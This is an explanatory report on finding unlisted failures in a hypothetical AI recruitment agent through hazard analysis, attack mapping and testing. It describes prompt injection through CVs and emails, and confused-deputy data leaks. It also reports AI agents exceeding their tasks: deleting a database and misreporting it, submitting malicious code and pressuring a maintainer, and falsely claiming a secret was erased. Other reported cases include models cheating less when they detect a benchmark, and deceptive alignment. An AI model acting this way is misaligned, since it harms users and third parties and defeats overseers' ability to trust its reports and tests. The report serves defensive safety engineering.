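| Would harm follow if the rejection email were... | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| missing? | The agent sends nothing to an applicant with no chance, who turns down other work while waiting |
| given wrongly? | The agent rejects an applicant whom the recruiter has moved up |
| mistimed? | The agent sends the email before the recruiter has reviewed the ranking |
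| stopped too early or too late? | The agent stops halfway through a batch, or keeps sending after the recruiter has paused it |

The last question applies only because the agent sends emails in batches. A single email is sent all at once, so nobody can stop it too late. Carlucci and colleagues found no unsafe control action of this kind for any of the seven commands they examined.

An agent with ten commands needs only 40 such questions.

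#### Step 4: causes

The analyst now looks for reasons why each unsafe action might happen, or why a correct one might fail. For a rejection that reaches an applicant whom the recruiter has moved up, the causes fall into four groups:

- The agent has the right information but decides badly. It reads the recruiter's note "not my first choice" as a rejection.
- The agent has a wrong picture of the world. It works from the list that it saved before the recruiter changed the ranking.
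- The agent gives the right command, but the command has no effect. It withdraws a queued email, and the email tool sends it anyway.
- The command works, but the situation does not improve as expected. The agent sends a correction after the applicant has accepted another job.

If the email tool checks the applicant's current status immediately before sending, it can block a rejection based on outdated information, whatever caused the agent's information to be outdated. The check would not help if the status in the database were wrong, so the provider still has to investigate how that could happen.

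### What studies of AI agents have found

Doshi and colleagues analysed a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. In their example, a user's appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. This disclosure happens without an attacker and with every tool working as intended.

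Their analysis led to two requirements. Emails about a change must not include private information without the user's permission, and the agent must promptly notify everyone attending an event that it changes. An email can therefore cause harm by revealing private information or by failing to arrive. The researchers turned the requirements into formal rules and checked a simplified model of the system. The checker quickly found ways for private data to leak without the rules, but found none with them, within the limited run length it could search. This supports the rules they chose, but the checker looks only for violations of those rules, so it would not have revealed a missing requirement.

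The paper restricts the approach to agents with a specific task, such as the recruitment agent, because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that does everything. The paper does not count hazards or test a second method on the same agent.

Carlucci and colleagues applied all four steps to a coding agent inside an imaginary AI company, based on public documents from real ones. They wanted to know how the company could lose the ability to check, reverse or stop the agent's changes. They started from six losses and identified eight hazards and 22 unsafe control actions. They then used a language model to generate about 250 scenarios and grouped these into 35 general types.

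One unsafe action is shutting the agent down too late. This can happen even when every component works, for example if the safety team recognises the danger but the company's approval procedure takes too long. A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) could easily miss this because it looks for broken components.

The study also shows that STPA is no better than a simple list of actions at covering open-ended tools. The agent can run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), but only two of the 22 unsafe actions involve them. In one, the agent fails to run a necessary command. In the other, it runs a command that goes beyond its task, which could mean anything from reading the wrong file to deleting a database. *ARGOS* (2026) makes a similar point about robots, arguing that analysts cannot start from a fixed list of functions when a robot's behaviour comes from open-ended instructions.

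Carlucci and colleagues used two other methods on the same company. With one, they checked the published rules for missing responsibilities and found, for instance, that no particular person had the authority to pause or restrict the model. With the other, they looked for problems that develop while every safeguard works normally. In one pattern, a human reviewer reads the agent's explanation alongside its code and tends to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently. A recruiter who reads the agent's reasons for a low score before opening the CV could make the same mistake.

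The researchers chose the three methods to complement each other, so the study did not test which was best. They ruled out FMEA and HAZOP on theoretical grounds without trying them, and did not confirm that any of their findings occur in a real company. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) likewise concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss, but any systematic method should be able to do that.

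### Choosing a method for unlisted failures

STPA works best for failures that nobody has listed, because one hazard can cover many routes to the same harm. It suits an agent with a short list of specific commands, but works much less well once the agent can run its own code. When it can, the provider should treat the limits on that code as controls and ask the same four questions about them.

STPA can miss small technical faults, especially if the analyst keeps the drawing simple. "The agent has wrong information about the applicant" is a correct cause, but it would lead few people to check whether the software can open files with Cyrillic names. An FMEA of the file reader might lead them to check this. HAZOP is the most useful of the three for examining the content of messages, because the guide words "more" and "other than" quickly help the analyst find leaked scores and mistaken identities.

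A recruitment provider could therefore use STPA on the whole system, HAZOP on the messages that carry personal data or decisions, and FMEA on the software components, but this would take time. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and notes that companies mainly use it where lives are at stake. A small provider could start by analysing the actions that nobody can undo.

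### An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal

Suppose the provider trained the recruitment agent to fill interview slots quickly. The agent learns to favour applicants who can come at short notice over those with jobs or children to work around. It then promptly sends the others polite, correctly addressed rejections.

An FMEA team would find no broken component. A HAZOP team would compare each email with the design and find that it matched the ranking. An STPA team is more likely to catch the failure, because it has already named an unfair rejection as a loss and can ask whether the agent might cause one while following its ranking perfectly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) stresses that an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create hazards.

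STPA lets the team record the wrong goal as a possible cause, but it gives them no way to discover what the model has learned. Barrett and colleagues say their framework does not attempt to address alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people intend. To detect the skewed ranking, the provider would have to compare how the agent treats otherwise similar applicants with different availability.

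A model that hides its goal is a harder case. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an example failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) entry for deceptive alignment, in which training rewards outputs that trick human reviewers. It rates severity as catastrophic, occurrence as low but above zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low. The resulting score justifies further investigation, but an analyst can write this entry only after thinking of the problem, and the entry provides no evidence about whether a particular model is deceptive.

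Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, ask when a badly specified goal counts as a hazard, since some safety arguments for advanced AI consider only harms as large as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars. The threshold is far lower for the recruitment agent, because interference with even one applicant's fundamental rights is a harm under the draft European standard. The provider therefore has to deal with a skewed goal long before it causes a catastrophe.

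### How far the results depend on the analysts

Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would plausibly draw a different control structure from the same documents and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which still depend on people's judgements but make them open to inspection. They did not measure how much the results would differ.

In the recruitment example, an analyst who draws applicants only as people who receive emails will not notice that their complaints go back to the agent, but someone who has recently applied for a job probably would. Barsalou recommends FMEA teams from several departments, with outside specialists where necessary, so the team here should include a working recruiter and an employment lawyer as well as engineers.

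FMEA scores are another source of disagreement, particularly for a new agent, because nobody knows how often it will confuse two surnames, for example, until it has handled many applications. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their hazards because they lacked operating data, and said that estimates from public documents would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding". A provider without such data should mark its occurrence scores as guesses and revise them after testing.

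Language models can make the work faster, but *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that the models estimate severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently, so people have to check the scores. Carlucci and colleagues also warn that their use of a language model may have skewed which scenarios they considered.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI-assisted hazard analysis tool. The hazards include a model call that the tool never logs, a report that goes out before anyone has resolved its errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. For example, a recruitment provider might copy a supplier's description of a calendar tool into such a program, and hidden text in the description could lead the model to leave the calendar tool's most dangerous function out of the analysis.

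An easy check is to have two people separately answer the four STPA questions for each irreversible action, then compare their answers. If only one writes that the agent might reject applicants before the recruiter has seen the ranking, the other may have assumed a safeguard that does not exist.

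## Mapping where an agent can be attacked

An attacker can turn a rare failure into a reliable one. The recruitment agent might misread only one CV in 10,000 as an order to raise the applicant's score, but once somebody discovers which wording causes this, any applicant can use it. Because accident rates are a poor guide to attacks, security engineers instead map the attack surface, which is all the points through which an attacker can influence a system or get something out of it.

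### Tracing paths through the recruitment agent

The provider starts by listing what is worth protecting. For each item, it asks whether someone could read it without permission, alter it or make it unavailable. An attacker might read applicants' CVs and scores, alter the ranking, or send so many fake applications that the agent is still working through them when the vacancy closes. The employer's name belongs on the list too, because applicants will believe an email from the hiring mailbox.

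The next list covers every channel through which outside content reaches the agent:

| Channel | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| CVs and cover letters | Applicants |
| Hiring mailbox | Anyone who knows the address |
| Web pages | Anyone, including people who dislike a candidate |
| Calendar | Staff, and outsiders who reply to invitations |
| Memory | The agent, using text from any other channel |
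| Tool descriptions and updates | The companies that supply the tools |
| Instructions and settings | The provider, the employer and the recruiter |

The provider then marks the trust boundaries, the places where content from an untrusted source enters a part of the system that acts on it. A CV crosses one when the file reader passes its text to the model. Memory can hide a boundary, because a remark saved from an applicant's email later looks like the agent's own note. The map should therefore give each note the trust level of its original source.

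Even a single email can contain both trusted and untrusted data, because the mail system supplies the sender's address but the sender writes the message. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that current agents do not reliably keep the two apart, a weakness that most defences against hidden instructions do not address.

IMDA's preference for access controls over instructions applies here too. An email tool that refuses every address except applicants' restricts the agent more reliably than a sentence in its instructions. Nannini and colleagues likewise hold that software outside the model should limit an agent's privileges.

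The tool inventory lists the permissions that someone could abuse. The agent can write scores, send emails, change the calendar, save notes and send web searches. Email is the obvious way out for stolen data, but a search query can also carry information to an outsider.

Outsiders can write directly to four channels (CVs, the mailbox, web pages and calendar replies), and the agent has these five permissions, so the provider has 20 pairs to check. Some of the resulting paths are:

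| Entry | Permission | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant's CV | Write scores | A better-qualified applicant loses an interview |
| An applicant's CV | Send email | Other candidates' scores reach a stranger |
| A web page about a candidate | Write scores | The agent marks the candidate down |
| An email in an interviewer's name | Change the calendar | An applicant loses an interview slot |
| An applicant's email | Save notes | The agent judges later applicants by a false preference |

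A provider who thinks of security mainly as preventing leaks would miss the attacks on the ranking, because those attacks can succeed without any data leaving the system. The attacker may not be an applicant, since a former colleague with a grudge could write the web page.

The provider can analyse these paths without inventing the wording of an attack. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, equates the potential impact of a prompt injection with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The provider can therefore ask what an applicant could do with direct access to the agent's email tool. The applicant could, for example, read the hiring mailbox and reject rivals in the employer's name. This is a worst case, since many attempts fail, and only testing can show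 how many.

### Why prompt injection is not an ordinary software flaw

*prEN 18282*, CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, distinguishes direct and indirect prompt injection. An attacker can give the system instructions directly, as input during an interaction, or indirectly, by planting them in data that the system processes later, such as hidden text in a CV. The recruitment agent is arguably open to both because it answers applicants' emails.

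SQL injection looks similar but has a reliable fix. SQL is a language for querying databases. If a website inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, the database can carry out any command hidden in that text. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text as data, whatever it contains.

A language model has no equivalent separation. The provider's instructions, the recruiter's request and the CV reach it as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), from which it predicts the next token. Developers can mark the CV as data and train the model not to follow commands inside it. This makes an attack less likely to work, but the model still processes the marks the same way it processes the CV.

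A programmer can remove a SQL injection path from the map by fixing the flaw, but improving the model only makes an attack along the path from CV to score less likely. David C argues that developers may never prevent prompt injection completely, and that a language model may be the wrong choice where an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk. This limit applies to the model but not necessarily to the whole agent, because ordinary software around the model can still block particular actions.

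### The confused deputy

The computer scientist Norm Hardy described a related problem in 1988. A compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, had permission to write to a protected directory that held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A user with no access to those records told the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had used its own permissions to do something the user was not permitted to do.

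An applicant who gets the agent to email other candidates' scores is also exploiting a confused deputy, because the agent can open a database that the applicant cannot. In Hardy's case, engineers could have made the compiler use the customer's permissions whenever it wrote the customer's files. That fix works only if the program can identify whose request it is carrying out. An agent cannot do this reliably, because the recruiter's request and the applicant's text arrive together. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable".

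Under Singapore's guidance, an agent's permissions should generally not exceed those of the person who authorises it. That limit does not prevent this leak, because the recruiter is allowed to read every score and email every applicant.

Access controls usually check each tool call separately. If an agent is allowed to read scores and to email an applicant, it can leak scores to that applicant unless a further rule limits what information may move from one call to the next. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes harmful sequences of legitimate tool calls that remain "in policy". In one example, a tool accepts requests to clear out old records. An attacker gets the agent to treat current records as old, and the agent deletes them and emails the affected data to an outsider.

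In the EchoLeak case, an email from outside could make Microsoft's widely used Copilot assistant send out data using the victim's permissions, without the victim clicking anything.

Harm can spread further if agents pass on their credentials. Sotiropoulos describes a coding assistant that leaks its powerful access key to a less privileged agent when handing over a task. An attacker who can send requests to the second agent can then get private code published or deleted. If the recruitment provider splits its agent into several, the map has to show which of them holds the access key for the mailbox.

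### What STRIDE, ATLAS and OWASP's list contribute

Microsoft's STRIDE is the best-known method for finding threats in a software design. Its letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action when nobody can prove it happened), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analyst draws a data flow diagram showing outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them, then checks each element for the kinds of threat that apply to it.

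Hidden text in a CV could cause the recruitment agent to tamper with scores, disclose data, and in effect give an applicant the recruiter's privileges. It could also cause a repudiation problem, because the log would record that the agent changed the score but not necessarily which document prompted the change. STRIDE sorts threats by their effects, so it helps the analyst notice these outcomes but not the weakness behind them.

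*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested three threat-modeling methods adapted to AI on a small company's system that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports. Even this modest system had 46 elements in its diagram, 27 of them data flows. The methods found different threats and gave limited help with the software supply chain and with security problems involving people. The researchers judged coverage against an existing list of ten risks, so they could not tell how many threats both the methods and the list had missed.

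One of the three methods, ThreatFinderAI, builds graphs of possible attacks using knowledge bases, including MITRE ATLAS. ATLAS is a catalogue, from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Tactics are an attacker's intermediate aims, such as gaining access or getting data out, and techniques are ways of achieving them. A provider can use ATLAS to check whether a path on its map resembles one that attackers have already followed.

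OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The right-hand column applies each risk to the recruitment agent:

| OWASP risk | In the recruitment agent |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Text in a CV replaces the task of ranking fairly |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent sends scores out through its permitted email tool |
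| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent reuses a recruiter's login beyond the task it was for |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A supplier's calendar tool contains hidden instructions |
| Unexpected code execution | Not applicable until the agent can run code |
| Memory and context poisoning | A planted note affects later applicants |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | A program poses as a candidate's scheduling assistant |
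| Cascading failures | A false score leads to a rejection and a cancelled interview |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident summary persuades the recruiter to accept a manipulated ranking |
| Rogue agents | The agent starts to act outside its purpose |

OWASP (2025) reports that more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to its list of ten risks for agentic applications, and that the review board included people from NIST and the European Commission. The list reflects wide expert agreement, but its order does not measure how often each attack happens. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) states that the risks are not theoretical, but it names a real case for only six of the ten. One of the six, an attack that made the agent Auto-GPT run hostile code, was a security firm's demonstration.

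The list overlaps heavily with Microsoft's taxonomy of failure modes. The overlap is weaker confirmation than it looks because two leaders of Microsoft's AI red team sat on OWASP's review board and Microsoft's taxonomy refers to earlier OWASP work.

OWASP also keeps a list for applications built on language models. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that "excessive agency" rose from sixth to third place in the list's 2026 edition. The term means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs. OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, a November 2026 guide, gives providers practical design advice for single agents and groups of agents.

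### Threat modelling adapted to agents

Several newer methods modify STRIDE. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category, A, for attacks specific to AI agents, and uses AI models to find threats in system diagrams. The new category is a useful reminder to consider these attacks, but it does little to distinguish between different kinds, such as memory poisoning and goal hijacking. Like HAZOP, the automated analysis is also limited to what somebody has drawn in the diagram.

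*STRIDE-AI* (2026) covers generative AI more broadly. The analyst maps the data flows, marks "probabilistic trust boundaries", looks for threats at each one, draws trees of possible attacks, and chooses protections by risk score. Treating boundaries as probabilistic suits agents well, because a model may usually ignore commands in a CV but sometimes follow them. The method defines elevation of privilege as jailbreaking, or getting a model to abandon its restrictions. This suits agents less well, because an applicant who makes the agent send an email has gained the use of a real permission, whether or not the model broke any restriction.

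MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers, including data operations, the framework that runs the agent's loop, and the environment in which its code runs. The analyst looks for weaknesses in each layer and follows their effects into the others. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) applies MAESTRO to agents that write programs to call their tools, and finds that calling tools this way enlarges the attack surface in all seven layers. It treats the environment that runs the code as trusted only if its isolation works. For the recruitment agent, which has five simple tools, analysing all seven layers may be more than a small provider needs, but it would become worthwhile if the provider added a code interpreter.

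### How security work enters safety law

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Like Article 9, it will apply to the recruitment agent from 2 December 2027. It lists several kinds of attack that providers must address where appropriate, including poisoned training data, attacks on confidentiality and inputs designed to make a model err. Hidden instructions in a CV are an attack of the last kind, although the article does not name prompt injection.

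An applicant is a third party, but a recruiter who uses the agent to look up a neighbour probably is not, so this misuse still falls under the general risk analysis in Article 9.

The draft standard prEN 18282 supports the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Its clauses follow much the same order as the attack map: assets and circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests. Its findings are meant to feed into the overall risk management system, and it does not set up a second one. The path from a CV to leaked scores should therefore appear in the same risk file as an email accidentally sent to the wrong person.

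A note to the draft's definition of cybersecurity risk, based on an older security standard, refers to harm to an organisation, although the introduction also mentions health, safety and fundamental rights. For Article 9, the provider therefore has to restate some findings in terms of the applicants they affect.

The draft excludes conventional cybersecurity, such as protecting the server that holds the applications database, so the provider needs other standards for that. It defines prompt injection, but its clause on threats to generative AI is only about a page long, and no clause heading mentions agents. Nannini and colleagues found that the working documents of January 2026 did not yet reflect OWASP's agentic list, which had arrived too late to be included. However, OWASP says that its *AI Exchange*, a separate 384-page security guide, had already helped shape both this draft and ISO/IEC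 27090.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, and public comments in Lithuania closed on 14 July. Publication is planned for 12 January 2027, eleven weeks before the planned date for the risk management standard. Both standards will need a citation in the Official Journal to gain legal effect.

ISO/IEC (2026) published ISO/IEC 27090, the international standard on security threats to AI systems, on 14 October 2026. It offers guidance for organisations of any size and has no special status under the AI Act. The security consultancy IsecT (2026) reports in *ISO/IEC 27090* that the standard gives about a page of advice on each of at least a dozen threats, including prompt injection. IsecT objects that the standard focuses more on threats that worry the system's owner than on those that affect users or third parties.

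SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that the US agency NIST launched the initiative in February 2026 to work on agents' security, identity and ability to work together. According to Captain Compliance's *NIST Launches Landmark AI Agent Standards Initiative*, a consultation on agent security closed on 9 March and another on agents' identity and authorisation closed on 2 April, with meetings for particular industries due to start that month. NIST plans to publish research reports, technical guidelines and model designs. The work on identity is directly relevant to the confused deputy problem, because a tool that can identify the person an agent is acting for can apply that person's permissions.

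### Failures and channels missing from the map

An attack map starts from an entry point, so it misses failures that no attacker triggers. In Sotiropoulos's example of a rogue agent, which involved no attacker, a coding agent from the company Replit invented a maintenance task for itself, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion. IsecT similarly criticizes ISO/IEC 27090 for largely disregarding design flaws, bugs and insiders.

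The provider can still reuse the second half of each path, since the agent could also email scores to the wrong person by mistake. This works for harms that come from using a permission, but not for software faults such as the unreadable Cyrillic file names.

The map also omits any channel that nobody knew about. A supplier might add a comments field to its calendar tool, or an error message might repeat part of the document that caused it. Either way, a stranger's text would reach the model through a channel the provider had not mapped. Recording the source of all text that enters the model during test runs would reveal some of these channels, but not those the agent never uses in a test.

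## Finding unlisted failures by testing

Running the agent can reveal failures that nobody predicted from a catalogue, a design or an attack map. In a test run, the recruitment agent might look up a candidate's article, find a co-author's address and write to ask how much of the work the candidate did. Every tool would have worked correctly, but the co-author would now know that the candidate was looking for a job.

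### Fixed thresholds and open search

The tests that Article 9(8) requires before release use metrics and thresholds fixed in advance. One metric for the recruitment agent might be the share of episodes in which it sends one applicant's data to another. An episode is one run on a task, from instruction to end. The provider might set the threshold at one episode in 10,000 and write a program that compares every outgoing email with the applications database. The email to the co-author would pass this test because it contains no other applicant's data.

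The provider therefore also has to search without a fixed definition of failure. Paragraph 8 does not clearly require this, but paragraph 2 requires the provider to identify reasonably foreseeable risks, and the provider of an agent probably cannot do that without watching it work. Once the provider has found the email to the co-author, it can define "contacts someone outside the application" as a failure, set a threshold for it and count how often it happens in every later version.

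*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) distinguishes tests, which provide evidence of how a system behaves, from controls such as documentation and procedures. Its robustness tests include extreme loads, deliberately injected faults and red teaming. For red teaming, the assessor checks whether it takes place. A provider could pass that check with a few hours of unimaginative testing, so its records should also show what the testers tried and found.

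For the recruitment agent, the main methods of open search would work like this:

| Method | What goes in | What the provider records | How a new failure comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Invented applications, imitation tools, deliberate faults | Every tool call, and the final state of the mailbox, calendar and database | The final state is not what a recruiter would expect |
| Human red team | People with a goal, such as getting an undeserved interview | Conversations, tool calls and testers' notes | A tester obtains something an applicant should not have |
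| Automated search | A starting scenario and a program that keeps changing it | Every version and the agent's response | A second program flags a record and a person reads it |
| Limited trial | Real vacancies and consenting applicants | Logs, complaints and recruiters' corrections | Someone objects, or a recruiter reverses a step |

### Simulated tools and replayed work

In a simulation, the agent works with imitation tools. The email tool accepts messages but doesn't send them, and the database contains invented applicants. The provider can cause faults on purpose, for instance by making the email tool time out just before a recruiter changes the ranking. This would show whether the agent sends outdated rejections the next morning, a possible failure identified in the design analysis.

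Invented test cases still reflect what their writers thought of. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI starts from real conversations instead. Researchers take a random sample of conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply. An automated audit then looks for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers decide before release how to count each kind. After release, they repeat the counts on real use to see how well the earlier counts predicted it.

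The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The researchers knew of only one significant new kind of misbehaviour in that period, which they call calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The audit would have caught this before release, but the researchers ran it afterwards and the failure was fairly common, so the result is little evidence of how well the method finds rarer ones.

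The forecasts can also be badly wrong. For GPT-5.4, the method predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, apparently mainly because the simulated environment did not match the real one closely enough.

Matching real conditions is harder for agents, because what a tool returns depends on the state of the outside world. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate tool responses and tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. Another model then tried to tell the real runs from the simulated ones. With a basic simulator, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

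The recruitment agent's provider could replay last month's vacancies with a new model in much the same way, if data protection law allows it. But the provider has no past episodes to replay before the agent's first release. OpenAI's main experiments also left out conversations with attached files and simulated only one reply at a time, while the recruitment agent spends most of its time reading attachments over many steps.

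### Tests that affect outsiders

Testing an AI agent can harm people outside the test if the test environment isn't fully isolated. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, discovered that this had happened during its hacking exercises. AISI had asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice then. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

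In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm and concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

The same rule applies to the recruitment agent, although its tools are far less dangerous. If the test had used a live email tool, the message it uncovered would have gone to the co-author.

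### Human red teams

People who are trying to break an agent often approach it in ways its developers would not. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents built on the OpenClaw framework. Each agent ran on its own isolated virtual machine and had lasting memory, an email account, a chat channel and the ability to run commands. Each also had an owner, and in many tests someone else asked the agent for things that only the owner should get.

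The testers found at least ten significant security breaches. One agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number in its owner's email. When the tester asked for the full emails instead, the agent disclosed the number along with bank and medical details. The agent would have passed a test with a fixed threshold that used only the direct question.

In another case, a tester asked an agent to keep a password secret and delete the email that contained it, but the agent had no tool for deleting emails. When the tester kept pressing, the agent offered to reset its email set-up. With the tester's approval, it did so, which cut off its own access to the mailbox. It then reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email on the mail provider's website. Someone working from a catalogue entry on data leaks would be unlikely to predict this failure, because it came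 from trying to protect a secret.

The owner learned that the report was false by checking the mailbox. Anyone testing the recruitment agent should likewise check the calendar and the sent mail, because the agent's closing summary may be wrong.

Shapira and colleagues argue that one example is enough to prove a vulnerability exists, and they did not try to estimate how often such failures happen. They also describe several attempts that failed. Their agents had no restrictions on tool use and could rewrite their own instructions, so many of the breaches could not happen in the same form to an agent with five narrow tools. The indirect request for a whole email could still work on the recruitment agent, because it answers applicants from a mailbox full of other people's messages.

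Public competitions attract many more testers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on one that covered 22 agents in 44 scenarios. Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 of them, about one in 30, made an agent break its rules. That rate partly reflects the participants' skill and persistence.

The organisers defined the forbidden behaviours beforehand so they could judge the entries. A competition set up this way is very good at finding new ways to cause known failures, but it gives participants little reason to report failures that nobody had listed. A provider that runs a smaller competition could add a prize for the most surprising failure.

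### Trials with real users

Some failures appear only when people use an agent for their own purposes. Anthropic's *Project Vend* let people use an agent this way in an office shop for about a month in 2025. The agent, which was based on Claude, searched the web for products, kept notes, chatted with customers and set prices. It could not send real emails, and staff of Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the trial, played the wholesalers.

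Besides the discounts and the underpriced metal cubes, the trial produced failures that few people would have listed in advance for a shop. For a while the agent told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. It later said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not know exactly what triggered this.

The follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), describes an agent that was ready to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. A staff member then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The logs would have shown what looked like an ordinary purchase, and only someone who knew the law could have recognised the failure. For the same reason, an employment lawyer should read some of the recruitment agent's records too.

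Anthropic's staff gradually got bored of tricking the agent, so they found fewer weaknesses. A provider that saw only this decline might have concluded that the agent had improved. Anthropic instead gave reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* access to the system, which lost the money and gave away the games console.

The recruitment agent cannot be tested so freely, because a mistake could keep somebody from getting a job. For high-risk uses like this one, Article 60 of the AI Act requires the national authority to approve the test plan and participants to give informed consent. The provider must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A rejection email can't be recalled, so during a trial the agent should only draft rejections and leave the recruiter to send them.

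A cautious trial finds fewer failures, though. If the agent's emails never reach applicants, the provider learns nothing about how the agent handles their replies. Applicants who agree to take part may also be unusually trusting or feel unable to refuse. A provider could let the agent send harmless messages first, such as confirmations that an application has arrived, and study the replies before allowing it to arrange interviews.

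### Programs that generate and judge tests

A program can try many more situations than people can. *SIRAJ* (2025) uses a language model to write test cases for agents. If the agent behaves safely, the program rewrites the case, for example by adding urgency or technical language, and tries again. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) applies automated red teaming in isolated environments to agents already in commercial use, and looks for recurring failure mechanisms.

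The provider could also test variations that are not attacks by changing one detail of a realistic application at a time, such as the file format, the alphabet of the applicant's name or the date when the applicant can start. If the detail doesn't matter for the vacancy, the score should stay roughly the same. The provider can run this check without listing the failures in advance or knowing the correct score. It could catch both the unreadable Cyrillic file names and the learned preference for people who can come to an interview at short notice, even though these failures are technically unrelated.

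For most other failures, the program needs a way to detect that something has gone wrong. Usually a second language model reads the record of each run. It may well miss a false claim about the salary if the provider asks it only about privacy and discrimination. Asking it whether anything in the record would surprise a recruiter will catch more, but people will have to read many false alarms.

A judge built on the same model as the agent may also miss the same things. In the second shop trial, the agent acting as chief executive was there partly to stop the shopkeeper from giving so much away, but it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic says the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model.

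Searching the records can fail for more ordinary reasons. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An evaluation partner had built hacking exercises that were supposed to run without internet access, but a configuration error connected them to the internet. Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 records and found three incidents.

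That search had missed a set of records. Staff found the fourth incident in them in August while preparing material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged records. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding the known cases again is some evidence that it worked, and a provider can create the same kind of check by planting a few failures in its test records.

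### Models that recognise tests

Test results are useful only if the agent behaves in much the same way in real use, and language models can often distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records as one or the other. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. It could recognise many of the tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a study by the institute in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

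Some models change their behaviour when they notice a test, though a model can also notice one and behave normally. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an example of such a change, using a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

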